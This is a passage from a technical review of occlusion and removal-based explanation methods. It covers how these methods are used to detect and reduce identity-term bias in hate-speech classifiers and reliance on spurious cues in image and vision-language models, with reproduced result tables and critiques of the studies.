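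$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $S$ is the list of identity terms, $\phi(w)$ is the SOC score of word $w$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the SOC score is squared, the penalty pushes both positive and negative scores towards zero. SOC averages over contexts, so "muslim" can still raise the classifier's score next to hostile words, as long as its average effect is small. Training used only five sampled contexts per term to save time. Another version penalised ordinary occlusion scores, which measure the word's effect in the actual sentence.

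Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments, largely with the original code. All figures are percentages:

| Training data and method | False alarms, original | False alarms, repeat | Hate caught, original | Hate caught, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, plain BERT | 22.2 | 29.5 | 66.8 | 57.7 |
| Gab, terms deleted | 10.2 | 15.7 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| Gab, occlusion penalty | 10.6 | 9.8 | 69.7 | 60.3 |
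| Gab, SOC penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8 | 25.4 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Gab, SOC penalty (α = 1) | 9.9 | Not reported | 69.4 | Not reported |
| Stormfront, plain BERT | 7.7 | 8.1 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Stormfront, terms deleted | 7.5 | 6.5 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| Stormfront, occlusion penalty | 4.6 | 7.4 | 51.1 | 53.4 |
| Stormfront, SOC penalty (α = 1) | 4.6 | 9.1 | 54.4 | 51.8 |

In the original Gab experiment, the stronger SOC penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the terms did, and the classifier caught nine percentage points more of the hateful posts. However, its F1, which also takes precision into account, was slightly lower than plain BERT's (66.7 versus 67.9), while the weak SOC penalty gave the highest F1, 69.5. No single setting gave both the best detection and the fewest false alarms, although these F1 differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

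After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by SOC score, which shows only that the penalty did what it was designed to do. Kennedy and colleagues also note that words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose, and conclude that the classifier had learned from the context of the identity terms. But "stayed", "ought" and "alive" also rose into the top 20, and it's hard to see how they relate to hate speech.

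### What the repeat confirmed

Purohit and colleagues concluded that they had reproduced the Stormfront improvements but not the Gab result, in which the SOC penalty gave better detection than deleting the terms. Judging by their numbers, nearly the opposite seems true. On Stormfront, the SOC penalty slightly increased false alarms, from 8.1 to 9.1 percent, though the difference is within the variation between runs. On Gab, the SOC classifier detected 66.2 percent of hateful posts, against 56.0 percent with the terms deleted, a ten-point gain about as large as the original one. They seem to have rejected the claim because their scores on Gab were lower overall, but the claim was about the difference between the two methods.

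The most repeatable reduction in false alarms was on Gab, where the simpler occlusion penalty brought them down to about 10 percent in both studies. Purohit and colleagues reported no result for the stronger SOC penalty on Gab, so its large effect there remains unconfirmed. They also tested a new Twitter dataset, where F1 rose from 51.6 for plain BERT to 66.4 with the SOC penalty and 69.1 with the occlusion penalty. These gains were far larger than on either original dataset, and it is unclear why.

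### Measuring reliance on sensitive tokens

These experiments covered one model and one fixed set of terms per dataset. Wang and colleagues ran a much broader study of whether explanations can be used to identify biased predictions, choose the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training.

The experiments used two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and examined bias by race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Jewish and Muslim). BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. Three language models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, were asked whether each comment was toxic.

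Wang and colleagues compared 16 variants of explanation methods, including occlusion, KernelSHAP, attention and several based on gradients. Gradient methods produce one number for every dimension of a token's embedding, so they tried two ways of combining these numbers. The mean keeps the sign, which shows whether the token supported or opposed the prediction. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, shows only the size of the effect. They also tried occlusion with and without its sign.

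To get one number per comment, they take the attribution score of the sensitive token with the largest effect. A sensitive token is one that identifies the group, and if $G$ is the set of sensitive tokens in comment $x$ and $a_j$ is the score of token $j$, then

$$\text{reliance}(x) = a_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in G} |a_j|$$

If "Muslims" scores 0.30 and "Islam" scores -0.45, the comment's reliance is -0.45. Wang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness, the change in the model's output when another group replaces the original one. They did this separately for each group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values. This average, the "fairness correlation", measures how well a method identifies predictions that depend on which group the comment names.

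The table gives results for race bias in Civil Comments, with comprehensiveness in percentage points:

| Method | BERT: fairness correlation | BERT: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: fairness correlation | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.2 | 0.27 | 20.1 |
| Occlusion without sign | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 22.5 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.5 | 0.14 | 10.3 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 4.8 | 0.32 | 12.3 |
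| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 11.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 11.5 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

### Spotting biased predictions

Wang and colleagues conclude that occlusion and the L2 methods are effective at spotting biased predictions. This seems reasonable for BERT, where a straight-line fit using occlusion would explain about 38 percent of the variation in unfairness. For Qwen3-4B, occlusion's correlation with unfairness is 0.27, so the same kind of fit would explain only about 7 percent.

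A weak correlation can still be useful for sorting comments. Wang and colleagues used the L2 norm of the gradient to divide 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions into a high-reliance half and a low-reliance half. Changing the group moved the output by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the high-reliance half and 0.09 in the low-reliance half. Someone who could check only half the comments would find nearly all the unfairness by checking the high-reliance half.

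Asking a language model to find the bias worked less well. Qwen3-4B identified only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as biased, and those had less individual unfairness than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, flagged 399, which averaged 4.42 points of unfairness compared with 2.35 for the others. Both models are weak by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

Wang and colleagues also asked six people to rate how much 48 predictions relied on racial bias after seeing different explanations. The ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when people saw unsigned occlusion scores and at 0.34 when they saw signed ones. Four of the six said the unsigned explanations helped them more. The study is tiny, but the preference makes sense because individual unfairness is also unsigned.

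### Choosing the fairer model

For each type of bias, Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of BERT, one with ordinary training and six with different debiasing methods. They also compared four prompts for each language model. They ranked the versions by average reliance on a validation set of 200 or 500 comments, and checked whether this ranking matched the one by individual unfairness on the test set.

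Some methods did well in some settings, but none consistently matched measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation comments. For the language models, that direct measurement ranked the versions perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes how a model's attribution scores behave, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Neither reliance nor fairness on the validation set predicted differences in group error rates on the test set better than chance.

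It is also unclear why anyone would use reliance to spot biased predictions, since calculating it requires a list of identity terms, and anyone with such a list can swap the terms and measure the unfairness directly. With two groups, a swap takes one extra run of the model, while occluding every word of a comment took Qwen3-4B about four seconds on a high-end processor. Occlusion seems more useful when no sensible swap exists, or when an auditor wants to find suspicious words that aren't on a list.

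### Reliance as a training signal

Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with a penalty similar to Kennedy and colleagues', using several explanation methods. For occlusion, they penalised the change in probability caused by removing all the sensitive tokens together, as one component. They chose the penalty's strength by balancing accuracy against fairness on the validation set.

The penalties consistently narrowed the gap between groups in how often classifiers missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy. For race bias in BERT, a penalty based on integrated gradients cut this gap from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0 to 78.0 percent. Individual unfairness fell from 3.6 to 3.0 points. But the gap in false alarms grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even when the researchers tuned the penalty to reduce it.

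Combining it with other debiasing methods reduced individual unfairness further, in some cases almost to zero. Those results don't include accuracy, which matters because a classifier that gave every comment the same score would also have zero individual unfairness.

Reducing bias in predictions does not necessarily make explanations equally good for every group. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, compared the words that explanations highlighted in hateful posts with the words people had marked. Agreement, a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness, still differed between groups after they had debiased the predictions.

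### Why faithfulness did not predict success

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful a method is and how well it detects bias. Across the 15 methods they tested on each model, the correlation between comprehensiveness and fairness correlation was 0.19 for BERT and 0.47 for Qwen3-4B. With so few methods, even 0.47 could easily be due to chance.

This finding is less damaging than it seems to the detection argument, which assumes that a removal score shows what the model relied on. The two versions of occlusion show why. They use the same removals and differ only in whether they keep the sign of the score. For BERT, dropping the sign raised the fairness correlation slightly but cut comprehensiveness from 13.2 to 0.8, probably because the top-ranked words then included some that opposed the prediction, so the effects of masking them partly cancelled out. Detecting bias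 depends on the size of the effect of one or two words, so it doesn't require ranking all the words in the right direction, as comprehensiveness does.

Wang and colleagues add that comprehensiveness is measured by masking words, while individual unfairness is measured by swapping them. If a classifier's score drops when "Muslim" is removed from a comment, the drop directly measures the effect of that removal, however well the method performs on average on other words. The finding is a good reason not to choose a bias detector by its faithfulness score, but it doesn't refute the argument that removal can detect bias.

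A more serious worry is that reliance may predict unfairness partly because both depend on how certain the model is. If a model is almost certain that a comment is harmless, most small edits barely change the probability, whether they remove a group's name or swap it. If the model is undecided, both edits can have large effects. Reliance and unfairness would then rise together even if "Muslim" mattered no more than any other word. This could help explain why unfairness was near zero in the low-reliance half of Qwen3-4B's predictions. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because attention weights don't directly depend on the model's certainty and still reached 0.62 for BERT. Sorting the same comments by the model's confidence alone would be a useful control, since it would show how much of the unfairness can be found that way.

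### Words missing from the list

An audit or penalty that uses a list of identity terms can miss groups that are not on it. Attanasio and colleagues tested this with the SOC penalty on BERT classifiers for misogyny in English and Italian, and for hate speech against many groups. The table gives subgroup AUC on template sentences, multiplied by 100, so higher is better:

| Data | Plain BERT | SOC penalty, usual list | SOC penalty, changed list | No list |
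|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 71.0 | 78.1 | 68.6 (without "woman" and "women") | 80.1 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.3 | Not applicable | 45.5 (machine-translated) | 48.6 |
| Hate speech, English | 69.4 | 56.2 | Not tested | 74.3 |

The penalty helped on the English misogyny data, but it did slight harm when two words were left out of its list. On the broader hate speech data, it did much worse than plain BERT even with the usual list, so an incomplete list isn't its only problem. None of the Italian classifiers did better than guessing, which would score 50.

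The last column covers Attanasio and colleagues' own method, which trains the classifier to spread each token's attention over more of the text. It needs no list and can also reveal words that the classifier has learned to interpret with too little attention to the surrounding text. In the English misogyny data, these words included "girls" and "stupid", but also "trying".

Wang and colleagues got a more reassuring result with a short word list. They measured reliance for pronouns alone, such as "he" and "her", and unfairness with 222 words for each gender, yet detection barely got worse. But their short list still covered both genders, while Attanasio and colleagues removed the main words for the group being tested.

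Even a perfect list of group names would miss hate speech that doesn't mention a group. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a statement that links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, which is plainly racist but contains no racial term to remove. All five commercial services they audited missed too much implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

### When a low score hides unequal treatment

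A low removal score for an identity term does not show that a classifier treats the group it names fairly. Developers can also build models that pass removal-based audits but still treat groups unequally.

A classifier can be biased without anyone intending it. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with the names of seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) above 95 percent on the full test suite. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Most of the gaps in false alarms disappeared when the sentences were identical except for the group name.

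The models' written reasons suggest why they made these errors. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it described the statement as personal dislike or denied that the statement targeted a group, yet it recognised an attack on a protected group in at least one other version of the same template. These reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decision, but they fit the pattern of errors. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly listed sex did not close the gap.

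Wang and Song did not calculate occlusion scores, but such scores could mislead here. If a model classifies "I really can't stand women like you" as a private quarrel, deleting "women" may change its output very little. An auditor looking for false alarms would take the low score as a good sign, even though the model erred by giving the word too little weight. A penalty that pushes every identity term's score towards zero could make this mistake more common, so its users need to check missed hate for each group as well as false alarms.

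## Using removal to detect reliance on the wrong cues in images

An image classifier can have an unintended bias that involves no social group. If it recognises cows by the grass they stand on, it may miss a cow on a beach. Grass is a non-core feature here because it occurs with the label "cow" in the data but isn't part of what the label means. Core features, such as the cow's head, are part of that meaning. Which features are core depends on the task, so grass would be a core feature for the label "meadow".

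The bias measures for text compare scores or errors between groups, so someone has to name the groups in advance. In images, the wrong cue can be almost anything. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, give examples such as a model that recognises doctors by their glasses or basketball players by a number 23 jersey. Bias between groups and reliance on a wrong cue overlap when the cue indicates a group, as when a model recognises nurses by women's faces.

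### The Token Spuriosity Index

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use leave-one-out to check whether a model relies on the object or its surroundings:

1. Run a vision transformer on a photograph, which it cuts into 196 patches, and record the probability of the correct class.
2. Drop one patch's token, run the model again and record how far the probability falls. Repeat this for every patch.
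3. Sort the patches into those inside the bounding box, a rectangle that people have drawn around the object, and those outside it.
4. Divide the influence of the outside patches by that of the inside patches.

This takes 197 runs per photograph. Dropping tokens also avoids most of the missingness bias that painted-over patches cause. If $\Delta_k$ is the fall in probability when patch $k$ is dropped, the average and maximum versions of the index are

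$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{average of } \Delta_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{average of } \Delta_k \text{ inside the box}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest } \Delta_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{largest } \Delta_k \text{ inside the box}}$$

Take an invented photograph with only eight patches, which a model labels "cow" with a probability of 0.90:

| Dropped patch | Position | Probability of "cow" | Fall |
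|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Inside | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Body | Inside | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Legs | Inside | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Watermark | Outside | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Fence | Outside | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Grass on the left | Outside | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Grass on the right | Outside | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Sky | Outside | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The falls average 0.04 outside the box and 0.05 inside it, so the A-TSI is 0.8. The largest falls are 0.15 outside and 0.10 inside, so the M-TSI is 1.5. Kang and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation, so only the M-TSI would flag this photograph. They generally prefer the M-TSI because an average over many patches can hide one strong cue.

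### What the index found in ImageNet

Kang and colleagues applied the index to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, leaving out 11,221 in which the box covered almost the whole picture. They compared three models with the same design but different training. One learned from labelled images in the usual way. DINO first learned without labels by matching the outputs of a "teacher" network, and MAE first learned to reconstruct missing parts of images. The table gives average scores:

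| Photographs | Index | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct (26,317) | M-TSI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| All three models correct | A-TSI | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| At least one model wrong (12,458) | M-TSI | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| At least one model wrong | A-TSI | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO had by far the lowest scores on photographs that all three models classified correctly. Because the design and the photographs were the same for all three, this is good evidence that training affects how much a model responds to patches outside the box.

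Kang and colleagues also conclude that correctly classified photographs generally have lower scores. That is true of DINO, but the other two models had a lower A-TSI on the photographs that at least one model got wrong. Their M-TSI was also lower on those photographs for objects covering more than 80 patches. The index tracks the probability of the correct label even when the model chose another label, so it can't show which cue led to a mistake.

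Among correctly classified photographs, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest average M-TSI scores for every model, between 2.56 and 4.99. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring photographs and found four common causes:

- Other objects often appear with the labelled one. Photographs of sports equipment usually include players, and the models focused on the people, uniforms or helmets.
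- Some objects are tiny. A ping-pong ball may fill a single patch, so the models infer it from the scene.
- Some classes look alike. Photographs labelled "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" can be nearly identical.
- Some boxes are inconsistent. In one photograph of rapeseed the box covers a few plants, and in another it covers the whole field.

In some photographs, the most influential patches covered a watermark. Watermarks and uniforms are clearly the wrong cues. But a space bar seems almost impossible to recognise without the keyboard around it, and an inconsistent box is the annotator's mistake. A high score for a class is therefore a reason to look at its photographs, but it doesn't prove bias.

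Kang and colleagues also trained the three models to classify invasive breast masses on mammograms from the VinDr-Mammo dataset. They compared the breast with everything outside it. In the high-scoring examples, the models gave weight to fat tissue in the chest. This is a useful warning, but it comes from a few selected images. The comparison also counts the whole breast as "inside", so it would not detect a model's reliance on the wrong part of the breast.

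### Where the index goes wrong

A bounding box only roughly marks the core features. It usually includes some background, and a watermark printed across the cow would count as part of the cow. Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis with exact outlines of the objects, and most scores changed by less than 0.05. But even with an outline, a watermark on the object counts as part of the object, and the keyboard around a space bar counts as a wrong cue.

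Dropping one patch at a time also misses cues that appear in several patches. Suppose that dropping both grass patches from the invented photograph lowers the probability of "cow" from 0.90 to 0.50. Grass would then be the model's most important cue, yet dropping the patches separately lowers the probability by only 0.02 and 0.01. In a real photograph, grass may fill a hundred patches, and losing one would probably change nothing. The index is therefore best at finding small, distinctive cues such as watermarks and worst at finding backgrounds, which people most often worry about. Removing the whole background as one component would be a better test.

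The M-TSI also depends on the size of the box. If all 196 influences were random noise, the largest would fall outside a 20-patch box 90 percent of the time, but outside a 140-patch box only 29 percent of the time. Chance could therefore explain at least part of why Kang and colleagues found higher M-TSI scores for small objects. They took the higher scores to mean that the M-TSI is better at detecting spurious cues for those objects.

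Dividing by the inside influence causes trouble when that influence is close to zero or negative, as these invented averages show:

| Average fall inside | Average fall outside | A-TSI | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 | Flags a photograph in which no patch matters much |
| -0.001 | 0.04 | -40 | Passes a photograph in which only the surroundings help |
| -0.002 | -0.001 | 0.5 | Suggests that the object helps, although dropping its patches raises the probability |

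Small falls in probability are common. Removing the most influential patch lowered the correct class's probability by an average of only 0.06 for the supervised model, 0.05 for DINO and 0.03 for MAE. Reporting the two falls alongside their ratio would make these cases easy to spot.

Kang and colleagues also compared the index with a method that adds noise to either the object or its surroundings. The two methods agreed on between 59.5 and 79.5 percent of 4,375 photographs about whether the model relied more on the surroundings. This is weaker support than it sounds, because if each method flagged a random 20 percent of the photographs, they would agree on 68 percent of them by chance.

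### Cues that nobody suspects

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the index against known spurious cues. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) show how such a test could work. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class as a spurious cue.

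To check that a network had learned the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network "spurious" if more than 85 percent of its answers switched to the cue's class. A "normal" network switched less than 10 percent of the time, whichever cue they added.

They then tested four kinds of gradient heatmap, but not occlusion. For hand X-rays with a tag, they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. Heatmaps from spurious networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they picked out the tag. But heatmaps from normal networks scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a user could easily conclude that a network relied on the tag when it didn't. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

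Occlusion should raise fewer false alarms of this kind, because removing a tag that the network ignores should barely change its output. But it has the same difficulty with unknown cues. If an auditor only looks at X-rays without the tag, there is no tag to remove, so the heatmap can't show how the network would respond to one.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. These are the median ratings for the classifier that relied on a spurious cue:

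| What people saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a user-supplied concept, such as stripes. People rejected the faulty classifier only when they had these scores and knew what to look for. The explanations made people a little more cautious, but a rating of 3 would not be low enough to prevent a faulty model from being used in a hospital.

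Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps do contain evidence of reliance on the wrong cue, but people can't see it. Using simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on an added cue and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of network had produced it. The classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time on one dataset and at least 98 percent of the time on the other. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with heatmaps for pictures of unrelated shapes without the cue.

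This shows that a spurious cue can leave traces throughout a network's explanations. However, the classifier had learned from 70 networks of each kind, and all the spurious ones had the same cue. An auditor who has only one network and doesn't know what the cue might be can't build such a training set.

A more practical approach is to generate a list of suspected cues automatically and test each one. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) does this for CLIP, a model that links images and text, after further training on ImageNet. The researchers identified concepts that the model wrongly associated with a class and added them to images of other classes. The model then recognised the correct class much less often and became more likely to predict the class associated with the added concept. Unlike removal, this test works on photographs that don't already contain the cue.

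### Training data with a known amount of bias

After finding a wrong cue, researchers still have to measure how much harm it does. Tong and Kagal trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses, varying the proportion of men and women in each class. They then counted how many of 200 heatmaps per network highlighted a feature they associated with gender, such as a face or hair. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find important regions in a network's internal feature maps.

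| Men to women among doctors (reversed for nurses) | Accuracy gap between groups, in points | Heatmaps on gendered features | Of all heatmaps, on gendered features with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 19.4 | 19% | 9.5% |
| 3 to 1 | 3.7 | 20% | 6.5% |
| Equal | 2.0 | 16% | 3.5% |
| 1 to 3 | 9.2 | 18% | 4.0% |
| All women | 25.9 | 19% | 7.0% |

The network trained only on female doctors and male nurses had an accuracy gap 13 times as large as the balanced network's, but its share of suspicious heatmaps was only slightly higher, at 19 percent compared with 16 percent. Someone who saw only the balanced network's heatmaps might have concluded that it was badly biased.

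Tong and Kagal blame the explanations for this, but the heatmaps may have been accurate. A network can use a face to find a nearby surgical cap or stethoscope without using the person's gender. Heatmaps and patch scores show where the evidence is, but not how the network uses it. Tong and Kagal got a better estimate by comparing error rates for men and women among the images with suspicious heatmaps. That requires sorting the images by gender, which the explanations were supposed to make unnecessary.

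### Answering without looking at the image

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can rely on a cue that isn't in the picture. For example, a model may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana that isn't yellow, because bananas usually are. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this language prior bias with a score called LPB.

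Let $p_{\text{LM}}$ be the model's answer probabilities when it receives only the text, and $p_S$ its probabilities when only the set $S$ of question tokens and image blocks is present. The value of the set is

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{LM}} \,\|\, p_\emptyset) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{LM}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

where $p_\emptyset$ is the result with all of them removed. A positive value means that the set brings the model closer to its text-only answer. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for each question token and image block, then combine the average for the question, $\bar\phi_T$, with the average for the image, $\bar\phi_V$:

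$$\text{LPB} = \bar\phi_T - \left[\ln\left(1 + e^{-\bar\phi_V}\right) - \ln 2\right]$$

A higher score means a stronger pull towards the answer the model would give without the image. If the question tokens average 0.05 and the image blocks average zero, the score is 0.05. If the image blocks instead average -0.40, the image is pulling the model away from that answer, and the score is 0.05 - 0.22 = -0.17.

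One test covered nine models on VLind-Bench-LP, a set of pictures that contradict common sense. Across all answers, the rank correlation between the score and correctness was -0.568. The lowest-scoring tenth of answers were 96 percent correct, and the highest-scoring tenth were 15 percent correct. Within single models, the correlation ranged from -0.17 to -0.73.

The text-only answer is typically wrong on VLind-Bench-LP, so a score that measures closeness to that answer should predict mistakes there almost by design. The score predicted errors with an AUC of 0.835 for all nine models on this benchmark, but only 0.63 and 0.64 for one of the models on two sets of questions about ordinary photographs. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expected this drop because models also make mistakes for other reasons. They add that a high score is not a fault when general knowledge is enough to answer the question.

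#### Six ways to make a token absent

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared six ways of removing tokens, using 100 questions and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. As a check, they removed the entire image and measured how far the answer probabilities were from those the model gives without an image. A perfect removal would score 0.

| What happens to an absent image token | Distance from text-only answer | Average LPB, right answers | Average LPB, wrong answers |
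|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't attend to it | 0.37 | -0.411 | 0.181 |
| Padding-token embedding replaces it | 1.45 | -0.467 | 0.034 |
| Average embedding replaces it | 1.38 | -0.662 | -0.154 |
| Token from a black image replaces it | 2.72 | -0.651 | -0.148 |
| Token from a grey image replaces it | 3.27 | -0.516 | -0.030 |
| Token from a blurred image replaces it | 3.14 | -0.422 | 0.138 |

Blocking attention came closest to having no image. The choice of method hardly affected which questions scored highest, since the scores from every alternative had a rank correlation of at least 0.947 with those from blocked attention. Part of that agreement arose because the black, grey and blurred versions still blocked attention to remove question tokens. But the average score for wrong answers changed sign between methods, so a score above zero doesn't mean the same thing under every method.

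#### Training against the score

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also added the score to the training objective as a penalty. They trained eight models on 6,000 yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs and tested them on VLind-Bench-LP. On average, accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher than after the same training without the penalty. Seven models improved by 2.2 to 7.9 points, and one got 0.4 points worse.

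The models were trained and tested on questions from different datasets, so they had learned something general. But the penalty trains a model to move away from its text-only answer, and doing so raises its score on this test. The gains don't show whether the models still do as well on ordinary questions, where the text-only answer is often right.

In another experiment, they searched for an instruction to put before each question that would lower the score, such as one telling the model to report only what it can see. This corrected 113 of 374 wrong answers (30.2 percent), while a fixed neutral instruction corrected 7. The search covered only questions the model had got wrong, and each had two possible answers, so any change of answer was a correction. Running the search on correct answers too would show how many it makes wrong.

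### Removing a cue partway through the network

Dropping a patch removes a cue before the network processes it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested removing the cue partway through processing. They ran a classifier on a photograph with a cue, such as a water background behind a bird, and on a matched copy without it. In the run on the original, they replaced the network's internal values at the cue's position in a chosen layer with those from the copy, then let the network finish.

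They measured how much of the cue's effect each replacement removed. Suppose the logit for the predicted class is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If replacing the values at an early layer lowers the logit to 5.3, it removes 2.7 of the 3 points, or 90 percent. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, it removes 10 percent.

Replacement still worked when the cue's influence began to spread to other positions, but it largely stopped working deeper in the network. The claim in the paper's subtitle that classifiers keep using cues after their removal applies only to removal partway through the network. A cue that never enters the network can't affect its answer, so dropping patches at the input remains a sound way to remove one. Heatmaps made from late layers, as Grad-CAM's usually are, look less reliable for locating a cue, because by then some of the information about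 the water may be stored at the bird's position.
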